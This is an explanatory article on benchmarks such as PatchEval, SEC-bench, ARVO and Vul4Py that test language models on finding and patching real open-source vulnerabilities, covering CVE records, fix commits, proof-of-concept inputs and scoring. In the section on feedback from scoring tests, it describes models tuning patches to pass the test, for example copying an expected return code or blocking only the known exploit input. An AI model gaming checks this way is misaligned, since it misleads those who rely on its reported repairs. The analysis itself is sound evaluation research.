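# Benchmarks that test language models on locating and patching real open-source vulnerabilities

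## What a vulnerability-repair benchmark asks a model to do

A vulnerability-repair benchmark is a set of test cases that measures how well a language model can find and fix security flaws in existing software. Most cases use a flaw that somebody found, reported and fixed in a real open-source project. The model receives the project's code as it was just before the fix and must locate the flaw, write a code change that removes it, or do both. The benchmark then checks the model's answer.

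Repair matters more as vulnerabilities become easier to find. The US National Vulnerability Database added 40,009 entries in 2024, 38% more than in 2023. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites this rise as a reason to automate repair. AI models now add to the number of reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported 1,596 from a scan of open-source software, and only 97 of them had a patch by 22 May 2026, according to *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (Giovanni Gatti Pinheiro, 2026).

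### The public record of a flaw

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability in a named product. For example, CVE-2021-29599 identifies a division by zero in TensorFlow Lite, a library for running machine-learning models on small devices. For each CVE, the National Vulnerability Database adds a description, a severity score, links, and usually one or more CWE classes. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) entry names a kind of mistake, such as path traversal or out-of-bounds write, and many CVEs can share the same CWE.

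The fullest account of a flaw is usually its advisory, which the finder and the maintainers publish once a fix is out. It explains what the flaw is, how an attacker could use it and which code it affects. Quality varies a lot. Some advisories name the file and the function, while others, as Gatti Pinheiro found, give only a short description with no location.

A benchmark is possible because this record links to the code. Open-source projects keep their code in version-control systems, which store every change as a commit. When a project fixes a vulnerability, the database record gains a link to the repository and to the fix commit, the change that removed the flaw (Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen, 2021, *CVEfixes*). The commit just before it still holds the vulnerable code. The difference between the two commits is the developer patch, so one public record can provide both a problem and a solution.

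### One flaw from code to test

An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a small C library reads image files, and each file may carry a caption:

```c
int read_caption(const char *data, size_t len)
{
    char caption[64];
    memcpy(caption, data, len);
    return store_caption(caption, len);
}
```

The function reserves 64 bytes and then copies `len` bytes into them without checking that they fit. A 40-byte caption is harmless, but a 200-byte caption overwrites 136 bytes of memory past the end of the array. This may crash the program or let the sender of the file take control of it. In the public record, this would be classified as an out-of-bounds write, and the advisory might state only that an image with a long caption can crash the library.

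Localisation means using that sentence to find the right files, functions or lines. The place where the unsafe copy happens (the trigger site) can differ from the place the developers changed (the patch site). Here, the copy happens in `read_caption`, but another function read `len` from the file and passed it on unchecked, so the maintainers could have added the missing check there.

Next comes the patch. As a unified diff, the standard text format for a code change, it could look like this, with a plus sign before each added line:

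```diff
     char caption[64];
+    if (len > sizeof(caption))
+        return -1;
     memcpy(caption, data, len);
```

Testing the patch requires an input that triggers the flaw, called a proof of concept (PoC). In the example, the PoC is an image file with a 200-byte caption. Writing past an array does not always crash a program, so testers build it with a sanitizer, which adds extra checks at compile time. These checks stop the program at an illegal memory access and report the error with the crash stack, the list of functions active at that moment. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) accepts a patch if the program compiles and the PoC no longer triggers a sanitizer report.

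A bad patch can pass that check. If a patch makes `read_caption` return immediately, the sanitizer no longer reports an error, but the library also stops storing captions. Regression tests, which are the tests the project already had, should catch this if one of them reads an ordinary caption. They would probably miss a patch that cuts long captions to 64 bytes and carries on. Nothing crashes and short captions still work, but the maintainers wanted an error, as the `-1` shows. Only a test of how overlong captions are handled can distinguish this patch from the maintainers' fix, and maintainers often add such a test in the fix commit. These tests, which *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) calls developer's tests, check whether a patch does what the developer intended on inputs close to the bug.

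### Three forms of the task

Benchmarks differ in how much of this path the model has to walk.

In the first form, the model only locates the vulnerability. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (VLoc Bench; Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) has 500 tasks of this kind. In each, the model gets a repository and the general description of a CWE, and returns a list of files. For the caption library, it would get the source code and a definition of out-of-bounds write that doesn't mention images or captions.

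Other benchmarks supply the location, which Wei and colleagues call a "location oracle", and ask only for the patch. *Vul4Py* (2026), a set of 100 Python CVEs, gives the model the files and line ranges along with the CVE. In the caption example, this kind of hint removes most of the difficulty because a competent programmer who knows that these six lines contain a memory error will see the missing check almost at once. A score in this setting therefore mainly measures how well a model writes fixes.

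The third form, often called end-to-end repair, asks for both. It comes closest to a maintainer's job, but the label covers tasks of very unequal difficulty, because a good advisory or a crash stack can give the location away. At the hard end, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, provide the repository and a threat model, meaning an account of the system and of who might attack it. The model learns neither the type of weakness nor the number of vulnerable places. (Their 250 tasks use new flaws planted in real projects, so the answer is not the published fix of a CVE.)

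An end-to-end test runs the patched program but does not record where the model looked, so a model that fails may never have found `read_caption`, or may have found it and written a poor check. Priyanshu and colleagues built a localisation-only benchmark partly for this reason.

Searching a repository takes more than one prompt and one reply, so most recent benchmarks test agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a terminal and a file editor. The model outputs a command, software runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model ends the task or uses up its budget. The harness is the software that prepares the project, runs the model and scores the result. Its design affects the outcome, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute their scores to the model and harness together.

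### Why detection is a different task

Much of the older research on machine learning and vulnerabilities studies detection, which means deciding whether a single given function is vulnerable. In detection, someone has already picked out the code to examine, whereas in localisation the model has to find it.

A deeper problem with the yes-or-no version is that a function's text often doesn't show whether it is vulnerable. In the caption example, the library is safe only if every function that calls `read_caption` rejects captions above 64 bytes, and the text of `read_caption` is the same whether or not they do. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined 81 papers on vulnerability detection published in leading venues between 2020 and 2024, and found that 88% framed detection as a judgement on a single function. In the most popular datasets, more than 90% of functions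 did not contain enough information for that judgement.

Models scored well anyway. Risse and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on word counts, ignoring the code's structure, and it did about as well as the state of the art. The high scores therefore probably came from chance patterns in the datasets and are weak evidence that the models can recognise flaws. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) drops yes-or-no scoring for the same reason.

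This objection mostly does not apply to repair tasks, because the model either has the whole repository and can read the callers, or is given a single function already identified as vulnerable and has to work out what is wrong with it.

### From lists of fixes to benchmarks for agents

The early collections contained only text, not runnable programs. *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced Big-Vul, which linked code changes to CVE descriptions in spreadsheet form. CVEfixes, by Bhandari and colleagues, was broader. Its first release covered 5,365 CVEs in 1,754 projects, with code from before and after each fix. Researchers who used such data for repair had no way to build and test the programs, so they commonly compared the text of a model's patch with the developer's. As *AgenticRepair* (2026) points out, this penalises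 correct patches that are written differently. In the caption example, `len > 64` and `len > sizeof(caption)` do the same thing but would not match.

Sets with working tests were much smaller. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2020) assembled 30 flaws in seven C applications, each with an input that triggers it, to evaluate ExtractFix, a repair tool that works backwards from a crash. *Vul4J*, a Java set from 2022, reproduced only 79 of the 912 vulnerabilities whose fix commits it examined, even with new triggering tests written where none existed.

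The format agents now work in came from ordinary bug fixing. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) gave a model the text of a GitHub issue and a complete Python repository, about 3,000 files on average, and asked for a patch file. At least one test had to go from failing to passing, and a median of 51 other tests checked that older behaviour still worked. Claude 2, the best model at the time, resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 issues.

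*CVE-Bench* (Wang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) applied the format to security. It took 509 CVEs from CVEfixes, in 120 popular Python, Java, JavaScript and PHP projects, restored the commit before each fix, and added a unit test for each CVE that follows the steps of the attack. The model receives the CVE description alone, with the path of the faulty file, or with both the file and the function. On the Python cases, SWE-agent, an early open-source agent, running on GPT-4, repaired 14.1%, 17.8% and just over 21% respectively. Given only the description, it mostly failed to find the code, and even with the location it mostly wrote patches that failed the test. These numbers need some care because the published table gives 127 JavaScript repairs at a rate of 17.81%, which implies about 713 JavaScript cases, more than the whole benchmark contains. Lee and colleagues also say that the labels in CVEfixes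 are only 51% accurate, and if that holds for these 509 cases, some of the location hints point to the wrong function. The scores are also dated, since the repair agent in *EviRepair* (2026) resolves 79% of PatchEval's 230 runnable tasks, averaged over three models.

*CVE-Factory* (2026) introduced LiveCVEBench, which has tasks in 14 languages. *PatchBench* (2026), like some earlier benchmarks, covers memory errors in C and C++, but its flaws are planted. The table lists both alongside earlier benchmarks.

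| Year | Collection or benchmark | Cases | Languages | What comes with a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Big-Vul, Fan and colleagues | 3,754 | C/C++ | Code change and CVE summary; no tests |
| 2020 | ExtractFix set, Gao and colleagues | 30 | C | Triggering input and developer patch |
| 2021 | CVEfixes, Bhandari and colleagues | 5,365 | 27 | Code before and after the fix; no tests |
| 2022 | *Vul4J* | 79 | Java | Test that triggers the flaw |
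| 2023 | SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues | 2,294 | Python | Issue, repository, tests (general bugs) |
| 2025 | CVE-Bench, Wang and colleagues | 509 | 4 | CVE description, repository, unit test |
| 2025 | SEC-bench, Lee and colleagues | 200 at release | C/C++ | Description, repository, PoC |
| 2025 | PatchEval, Wei and colleagues | 1,000 (230 runnable) | Go, JavaScript, Python | Description; security and functionality tests for the 230 |
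| 2026 | LiveCVEBench, *CVE-Factory* | 190 | 14 | Bug report and repository |
| 2026 | CVE-Bench, Gatti Pinheiro | 20 | Python | Advisory or a shorter hint; hidden security tests |
| 2026 | *Vul4Py* | 100 | Python | File and line hints; exploit and functional tests |
| 2026 | VLoc Bench, Priyanshu and colleagues | 500 | 6 package ecosystems | CWE description; code before and after the fix |
| 2026 | *PatchBench* | 213 | C/C++ | PoC and sanitizer report; planted flaws |
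| 2026 | CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 250 | 8 | Threat model; planted flaws; exploit and functionality tests |

Two unrelated projects in the table are called CVE-Bench. Gatti Pinheiro, an independent researcher, maintains the smaller one, which draws on vulnerabilities from late 2025 and early 2026 in 18 Python projects. A third project, also called *CVE-Bench* (2025), has agents attack web applications with 40 known CVEs and involves no repair. Lee and colleagues used typographic symbols to distinguish two of the three in 2025, and the name CWE-bench differs by only one letter. A "CVE-Bench score" quoted without a citation could therefore be the success rate for either repairs or attacks.

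## Turning a CVE and its fix commit into a test case

A CVE record describes a flaw and often links to a fix, but a test case has to be runnable. To build one, someone has to recover the vulnerable code, get it to compile, find an input that triggers the flaw, and check that the input no longer triggers it after the fix. Most CVEs don't make it through all of these steps. Wei and colleagues report stage by stage how the 1,000 CVEs in PatchEval shrank to 230 runnable cases.

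### Choosing the records

Wei and colleagues first chose the programming languages. Six ranked both among the ten most widely used and among the ten with the most CVEs: Python, C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. The team dropped C, C++ and Java because earlier benchmarks already covered them. They then chose the types of weakness, starting with the 110 of 943 CWE entries that had more than 100 CVEs each. They kept the 65 that can occur in all three of Python, JavaScript and Go and that had at least ten CVEs with a public developer patch. The 1,000 CVEs are National Vulnerability Database records that fall under these 65 types.

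Other benchmarks start from the GitHub Advisory Database or from Google's OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) database. The three overlap, so one flaw can appear under several identifiers and enter a benchmark twice unless duplicates are merged. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, searched all three for flaws in 230 open-source AI components and got 3,790 records. They merged records that listed each other as aliases or linked to the same commit or issue, leaving 2,888 distinct flaws.

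Another source is OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed more than 1,000 open-source projects since 2016. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash, and the crashing input is a ready-made PoC. Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *ARVO*, turned the OSS-Fuzz archive into a dataset of bugs that anyone can rebuild. They selected 8,921 issues that OSS-Fuzz had automatically labelled as security bugs, as reproducible and as fixed, and have so far rebuilt 6,138 of them in 311 projects. Only 221 have a CVE identifier. A benchmark that draws on ARVO therefore consists mostly of bugs that never became CVEs and were classified as vulnerabilities automatically from the crash report.

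### Finding the fix commit

The National Vulnerability Database stores whatever fix link somebody reported and, as Mei and colleagues point out, does not verify it. Benchmark builders vary in how strictly they treat these links. *Vul4Py* starts from Python advisories in OSV that show some sign of a PoC, and keeps an advisory only if it leads to exactly one fix commit. This rule gives each case a clear vulnerable version and fixed version, but excludes every flaw that took the maintainers two attempts to fix.

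Lee and colleagues accept fixes spread over several commits when they build SEC-bench. A language-model agent called the fixer reads the candidate commits, picks out the relevant changes and combines them into one patch. If no existing fix works, the agent writes its own, so the reference patch isn't always the developers' work.

An OSS-Fuzz bug may have no single fix commit to link to. OSS-Fuzz rebuilds most projects about once a day and marks a bug as fixed when the PoC stops crashing the program, which narrows the fix down to a range of commits. For one bug in the image-processing program ImageMagick, the range held 14 commits that changed 83 files, and the commit recorded as the fix only updated a change log. Mei and colleagues find the actual fix by bisection. Their software builds a commit in the middle of the range and runs the PoC. If the program still crashes, the fix came later;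 otherwise, the fix is that commit or an earlier one. Each build halves the range, so 14 commits need about four builds. When a commit doesn't compile, the software tries an adjacent one, and when most don't compile, it tests them one at a time.

### Rebuilding old code

A project's old source files are easy to restore from version control, but everything else needed to compile them is harder to recover. ImageMagick depends on 15 components whose interfaces change often, so a 2018 release may not build against their current versions.

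OSS-Fuzz's own tool for reproducing old bugs rolls back the main project but leaves its dependencies at their current versions, while ARVO rolls back both. If there is no record of the right dependency version, ARVO uses timestamps to choose one from the same period as the main project's commit. When Mei and colleagues tried both tools on 100 randomly chosen bugs, the OSS-Fuzz tool reproduced 37 and ARVO reproduced 81. The difference was largest for the 24 bugs in projects with five or more components, where the OSS-Fuzz tool reproduced none and ARVO reproduced 21.

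Dead download links also cause failures, because many old build scripts fetch files from addresses that no longer exist. Just 53 replacements covered the whole dataset, which spans eight years of bugs.

### Separating the fix from unrelated edits

Developers often put a security fix in the same commit as other work, such as refactoring, a new feature or documentation changes. Wei and colleagues call these tangled commits. Suppose one commit to the caption library from the previous section adds the length check to `read_caption` and renames a variable in the function that writes log messages. A dataset that labels every changed function as vulnerable would label `read_caption` correctly but mislabel the logging function.

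With the wrong label, a model that names only `read_caption` appears to have found half of the flaw. This matters most in a localisation test such as VLoc Bench, where the answer is just a list of files. If the benchmark gives the location as a hint, the hint will direct the model to the logging code. Any scoring method that compares patch texts will also penalise a model for not changing the log messages.

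Errors of this kind are common in the older collections. About half the labels in CVEfixes are correct. Mei and colleagues cite a manual check that found 60% of labels correct in DiverseVul, another C and C++ dataset, and only 25% in Big-Vul. Tangled commits probably cause many of these errors.

For PatchEval, four security researchers manually compared the changes in every fix with the CVE description and the CWE entry, and kept only the lines needed to remove the vulnerability. Eight senior experts then reviewed all 1,000 patches and revised 103 of them. In some, the first team had separated the edits wrongly, and in others the fix itself was unsuitable, for example because it deprecated a function instead of repairing it. That so many patches needed revision after specialists had read every one is a reason to doubt labels that a script copied straight from the commits.

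Minimising patches also makes the problems look smaller. In PatchEval's runnable set, 165 of the 230 reference patches change 20 lines or fewer. *Vul4Py* counts every line the developers' commit changed in Python files other than tests. Its median is 65 lines, and only about a tenth of its fixes change 19 lines or fewer. The two sets contain different flaws, so minimising may not explain the whole gap. The location hints in *Vul4Py* come from the same commits, so if a commit mixes the fix with unrelated edits, the hints include those edits too.

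### Obtaining a PoC that fails before the fix and passes after

For each of the 1,000 cases, Wei and colleagues first checked whether the maintainers had committed tests for the flaw with the fix or close to it. They then built the versions before and after the patch and ran the tests on both. A test counted as a valid PoC only if it failed on the old version and passed on the new one.

The team found public PoCs for 442 CVEs and allowed two hours to reproduce each. They succeeded with 192 (43%). Many of the other attempts failed because the public material did not fully specify the environment the PoC needed. For the remaining 558 CVEs, the team tried to write a PoC from scratch, working out the root cause and triggering conditions from the database entry and any technical reports. With the same two-hour limit, they succeeded with 38 (7%), bringing the total to 230 runnable cases. At two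 hours per CVE, the work would have taken at most 2,000 hours, about one person's working year.

Lee and colleagues used language models to build the test cases. They began with 38,201 OSV records and kept 4,836 with adequate bug reports, then narrowed these to 898 with an available sanitizer report. A builder agent compiled the project, an exploiter agent found or wrote a PoC, and a fixer agent produced the reference patch. A manager agent checked each result and sent back poor work. The builder succeeded in 81.7% of cases, the exploiter in 39.4% of the cases that reached it, and the fixer in 69.2% of the remainder. This left 200 cases, or 22% of the 898, close to PatchEval's 23%. In both projects, the PoC was the hardest part. The average cost was $0.87 per case.

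*SEC-bench* describes this process as fully automated, but two of its authors still inspected all the verified cases by hand. They compared the agents' patches with the official ones to check that none simply deleted the vulnerable code. A script then found 17 cases with problems, such as a patch that no longer applied to the code in the container, and the authors repaired these by moving each case to a different starting commit. SEC-bench has since grown to 300 tasks, according to *PatchBench*.

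More recent automation does considerably better. *CVE-Factory* rebuilt 215 of PatchEval's tasks from the same initial information. Its reference solutions passed in the experts' environments 95% of the time, and the experts' solutions passed in its environments 96% of the time. People had already reproduced those 215 flaws, so they were probably among the easier ones. *CVE-Factory* also ran on 454 CVEs from May to December 2025, which is a better test, and 66.2% of its reproductions passed manual validation. Much of PatchEval's loss was therefore probably due to the two-hour limit on human work rather than the flaws themselves.

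### What the before-and-after check can miss

A test that fails before the fix and passes after it can still be a poor test of whether other patches remove the flaw. If the maintainers' test for the caption library requires `read_caption` to return exactly `-1`, a patch that rejects long captions with a different error code will fail, even though it is just as secure.

Some of PatchEval's original PoC tests came from the projects' regression tests and were too closely tied to particular patches, according to the benchmark's repository page, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). In July 2026 the developers released a revised version, PatchEval-Verified, with these tests rewritten to check whether the vulnerability is gone, whatever form the fix takes. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable.

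*Vul4Py* also takes its exploit tests from fix commits, and checks each one by hand against three criteria. The test must assert something about security, for example that the program rejects a malicious input. It must run the code that the fix changed. Its scenario must also match the one in the advisory. These criteria remove tests in the same commit that are unrelated to the flaw, but they don't rule out a test that accepts only the developers' way of fixing it.

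When Mei and colleagues built ARVO, they did not require the rebuilt program to crash at the same address, or with the same type of error, as in the original report. In some ARVO cases, the input may therefore trigger a different bug from the one on record.

### When the developer patch is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the fix commit fixed the flaw. Mei and colleagues found a heap buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed by a commit that only edited a README file. The real fix, which corrected a wrong size in a memory copy, came nearly two years later. Until then, the PoC was public and the record incorrectly listed the flaw as fixed.

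About 1,500 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records (14.5%) were wrong in some way. In some, the crash did not occur reliably, and in others the fix was outside the recorded commit range. More than 300 of the supposedly fixed bugs still crashed the newest version of the program.

If a benchmark included the README case without checking it, it would label a text file as the location of a memory error, and its "fixed" version would still be vulnerable. Running the PoC on both versions catches this. It doesn't catch a commit that only stops the PoC from reaching the flaw, such as a change to the compiler settings or to the small program that feeds inputs to the library during fuzzing. Because the crash disappears at that commit, bisection identifies it as the fix, and the benchmark labels the wrong code as the location of the flaw. A model that repairs the actual flaw then appears to have edited the wrong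 place.

Mei and colleagues estimate that 89.4% of the fixes they located are correct, and say most of the errors are changes of this crash-suppressing kind. They hand-checked 300 cases to get this estimate, all drawn from the bugs that ARVO shares with an older dataset. Those bugs come from simple projects, which have 0.83 dependencies on average, compared with 4.05 for ARVO as a whole. The share of correct fixes could well be lower for the complex projects, which are ARVO's main addition.

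An incomplete reference patch is harder to spot because it stops the known PoC but not a similar input. A benchmark that checks only the known PoC will then accept a model's patch with the same gap, and comparing the two patches won't reveal it. Meta filtered for this when it built AutoPatchBench, a set of C and C++ repair tasks, from more than 5,000 ARVO bugs. It kept a bug only if the developer's fix changed source code outside the fuzzing setup and the fixed program survived another round of fuzzing without a new crash. Together with other conditions, such as a consistent crash and a usable crash stack, these filters left 136 cases. *PatchBench*, which moves old flaws into newer versions of their projects, relied on a manual audit of every reference patch. The audit discarded tasks where the patch missed the root cause and, more often, removed unrelated changes from patches that fixed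 it.

PatchEval-Verified kept its 230 cases and strengthened the tests. Each case comes with a patch based on the original CVE fix, and *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* warns that this patch may fail the new tests. When it does, a model needs a better fix than the maintainers' to pass.

### Adding tests of ordinary behaviour

A benchmark also needs tests of normal behaviour to catch patches that merely disable a feature. For PatchEval, Wei and colleagues searched each repository by hand for existing unit tests that cover the patched code. They started with tests located beside the patched files or dependent on them, then widened the search.

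Some projects have no suitable tests. Ma and colleagues count 176 of PatchEval's 230 runnable cases as having functionality tests. By that count, the PoC alone determines the result in the other 54, as it does in all of SEC-bench.

*Vul4Py* made both kinds compulsory. To enter the set, a case needs an exploit test that fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, and a functional test suite that passes on both. Its authors then measured what the second requirement adds. They ran six repair systems on the 100 cases, and 119 of the resulting patches passed the exploit test. Fifteen of these broke the functional tests. Two of the authors read the remaining 104 and judged 98 to be equivalent to the developers' fix. An exploit test alone would thus have let through about one patch in eight that fails the project's own tests. (A few of the fifteen may be sound patches that tripped over a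 brittle test, as the authors acknowledge.)

The same experiment shows how much the setup can affect a score. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 41 correct repairs when run in the OpenHands agent and 4 when given a single prompt. The authors attribute the difference to the ability to run code and revise. But the agents also received the validation commands, with instructions to produce a patch that passes both sets of tests. Some of the gap therefore comes from the agents' ability to rerun the tests that later graded them, which the directly prompted model could not do, rather than from skill at repair.

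The final step is to preserve this setup so that it keeps working. Most benchmarks use Docker containers, which bundle a program with its compiler, libraries and settings so that it behaves the same on any machine. PatchEval has one Docker image per CVE, and the full set needs about 500 GB of disk space. ARVO has two images per bug, one with the flaw and one with the fix, and a single command rebuilds the program after a change. *Vul4Py* instead uses a separate Python environment for each case, with every package fixed at a known version. Without such packaging, each research group would have to rebuild the programs itself, which for ARVO took about four weeks on a 192-core server.

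### Which vulnerabilities survive

| Benchmark or dataset | Starting point | Usable cases | What a case needed to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchEval | 1,000 CVEs | 230 | A PoC that the team could reproduce or write in two hours |
| SEC-bench | 898 CVEs with sanitizer reports | 200 | Agents that could build the project, trigger the crash and produce a fix |
| ARVO | 8,921 OSS-Fuzz bugs | 6,138 so far | A crash before the fix and none after |
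| AutoPatchBench | Over 5,000 ARVO bugs | 136 | A consistent crash and a fix that withstands more fuzzing |
| *Vul4Py* | Python advisories with signs of a PoC | 100 | A single fix commit with a security test, and working functional tests |

Each of these filters favours some vulnerabilities over others, and the language filter is the most visible. In the figures that Wei and colleagues use, Python, JavaScript and Go together account for about 17% of CVEs, while C alone accounts for 19%. SEC-bench and ARVO cover C and C++ and leave out nearly everything that PatchEval covers.

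The type of flaw matters at least as much. A benchmark that relies on sanitizers can contain only flaws that a sanitizer reports, which leaves out flaws like a missing permission check that don't cause a crash. Mei and colleagues say that ARVO excludes logic flaws for this reason. They say it also excludes race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of events, when that timing is hard to reproduce. When they tried their method on 100 bug reports for the Linux kernel, 20 of the kernels built and ran but didn't crash in the time allowed, typically because the bug was a race condition. PatchEval doesn't need a crash, but it also lost variety between its full set of CVEs and its runnable cases. The 1,000 CVEs cover 65 kinds of weakness (CWEs), while the 230 runnable ones cover only 39.

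The share of candidates that survive also depends heavily on the project. SEC-bench kept 21 of 34 candidates from mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, but only 2 of 48 from PHP. Lee and colleagues attribute the PHP result to a very large codebase and to flaws that require deep knowledge of the language's internals. Because of these differences between projects, five projects supply 132 of the 200 cases. One of them, the multimedia toolkit GPAC, supplies 43, so doing well on GPAC raises a model's overall score considerably.

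*Vul4Py* includes only fixes that came with tests, and *PatchBench* includes only projects with a working fuzzer and unit tests. Maintainers who write a test for every security fix probably keep tidier code, and an agent in such a project can check its work as it goes. Vulnerabilities in a neglected library with no tests may be much harder to repair, and these benchmarks contain few or no such libraries.

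The surviving flaws are also unusually well documented. Of PatchEval's 230 cases, 192 (83%) already had a public PoC. By contrast, Lee and colleagues cite a study of 75,807 CVEs in which only 4.2% had public exploit code within a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, since PatchEval also counts tests from fix commits, but the gap is very wide. The fixes also tend to be compact, with 202 of the 230 reference patches changing a single file.

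All this limits how well a score generalizes to CVEs as a whole. If a model repairs 80% of PatchEval's runnable cases, which is 184 flaws, its success rate on the original 1,000 could be anywhere from 18% to 95%, depending on how it would do on the 770 that nobody could run. The true figure is probably below 80%, because a vague description or an environment that nobody can rebuild makes a flaw harder to repair as well as harder to reproduce. The 1,000 were also selected from three languages and the more common types of weakness. *Vul4Py* appropriately limits its claims to open-source Python code with reproducible tests.

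## What the model is told and which tools it gets

A CVE comes with a lot of public material, and benchmarks differ in how much of it they give the model. For the caption library, the model could get only a definition of out-of-bounds write, or it could also get the line number of the `memcpy` call and a test to rerun until its patch passes. The second task is much easier, so a score is hard to interpret without a list of what the model was given.

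The table shows the usual inputs, roughly from least to most informative.

| Input | In the caption example | Where a model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness class only | A definition of out-of-bounds write | VLoc Bench |
| Advisory or CVE description | "An image with a long caption can crash the library" | PatchEval, end-to-end setting |
| Crash report | A sanitizer error and a crash stack that includes `read_caption` | C/C++ cases of Le and colleagues |
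| PoC | The image with the 200-byte caption | PatchBench, together with the crash report |
| Vulnerable function | The text of `read_caption` | PatchEval, location setting |
| Exact lines | The line with the `memcpy` call | *Vul4Py* |
| Feedback from the scoring tests | "Still crashes", after each attempt | PatchEval, feedback setting |

A few benchmarks give the model less than a weakness class. According to a comparison by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, CWE-bench supplies only a threat model, and CyberGym-E2E, a set of 920 C and C++ bugs from OSS-Fuzz, supplies nothing about the flaw. They also list ZeroDayBench, which has 22 tasks and uses five levels of information.

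The order is approximate because some inputs describe the flaw and others describe its location. An advisory that names the function may help the model more than the function's code alone. The prompt in *Vul4Py*, for example, includes the lines that the developers changed but only the CVE number, with no description of the flaw.

### Removing one part of the prompt at a time

Wei and colleagues tested several of these inputs on PatchEval's 230 runnable cases, using ten models released between March and September 2025. In the standard setting, the model got the text of the vulnerable function and one attempt to fix it. The prompt also included instructions to reason step by step (analyse the flaw, choose a repair strategy, write the code) and background knowledge, which consisted of the CVE and CWE details and an example fix for an older CVE with the same type of weakness in the same language.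 The other settings each changed one component. Every number in the next table is a count of repairs out of 230.

| System | Standard prompt | No reasoning instructions | No knowledge | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 43 | 22 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 51 | 29 | 122 |
| o3 | 40 | 41 | 28 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41 | 43 | 25 | 65 |
| Mean of all ten models | 41.2 | 42.0 | 25.2 | 93.5 |
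| SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | – | 30 | 105 |
| OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | – | 48 | 129 |

Without the knowledge block, GPT-4.1 made 22 repairs instead of 43, and the ten models together made 39% fewer. They were still given the vulnerable function, so knowing where to look was often not enough. The experiment removed the CVE description and the example fix together, so it doesn't show which one mattered. The difference is important because a model can copy the pattern of a similar fix with much less understanding than it needs to work from a description.

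SWE-agent made 23 fewer repairs without the block, and OpenHands made one fewer, although both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and could read the whole repository.

Removing the reasoning instructions made almost no difference. Total repairs rose from 412 to 420, and no model's count changed by more than five. This may be partly because some of the models, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reason before answering regardless of the prompt. GPT-4.1 doesn't, but its count still stayed at 43.

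### Feedback from the tests that decide the score

Feedback had by far the largest effect. The harness ran each patch, returned the compiler errors or failing PoC cases, and let the model try again, for five rounds by default. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's repairs from 52 to 122, and to 134 with ten rounds. Feedback helped more than knowing the flaw's location. SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro made 53 repairs when it was given the vulnerable function, 32 when it had to search for it, and 87 when it had to search but got feedback.

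Some of this gain reflects ordinary good practice, since developers also compile their code, read the errors and try a patch against the PoC before they ship it. But feedback from the test that decides the score changes the task, because the model can then search for any change that makes the failure go away, without having to work out from the description what a safe program would do.

The over-strict caption test, for example, accepts only `-1`. Its failure message shows the expected value, so a model that first chose another error code can switch to `-1` on the next attempt. This raises its score without improving its analysis of the flaw. In the worst case, the feedback could lead the model to write a patch that rejects the 200-byte caption in the PoC but still lets a 100-byte caption overflow the array.

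Some of PatchEval's original tests were also too strict, so part of the gain from feedback probably came from the model reworking sound patches to pass them. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 193 of the 230 flaws (84%) in PatchEval-Verified, which uses revised tests. The model started with the CVE description and the repository, and had one submission per flaw. The 2025 models had much more to gain from feedback than this 2026 model.

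Extra attempts help even without feedback. On CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, succeeded in 67.1% of single attempts and solved 79.2% of tasks at least once in four independent attempts. Wei and colleagues compared several rounds of feedback with a single attempt, so part of the gain they measured may come from the retries alone.

### What tools add when the scoring tests stay hidden

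In PatchEval, feedback from the scoring tests helped Gemini 2.5 Pro far more than agent tools for searching the repository and running commands. Given the vulnerable function but no feedback, the model made 52 repairs from a single prompt, 53 in SWE-agent, 49 in OpenHands and 43 in Claude Code. With feedback added, it made 122 repairs without an agent, 105 in SWE-agent and 129 in OpenHands.

Access to the scoring tests therefore probably also explains much of the tenfold gap in *Vul4Py* between Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) running in OpenHands and the same model given a single prompt, although the two benchmarks tested different models on different flaws. The agent software also mattered, since with the same model, hints and test commands, OpenHands made 41 correct repairs, Trae Agent 29 and SWE-agent 22.

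Limits on time and steps can have an even larger effect. DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) made 44 repairs in PatchEval from a single prompt but 6 in Claude Code, where 218 of its 224 failures hit the 30-minute limit. Wei and colleagues suspect that Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models, works badly with other companies' models, but they couldn't inspect its internal steps to confirm this. Whatever the cause, the 6 repairs are a poor measure of how well DeepSeek-R1 repairs code.

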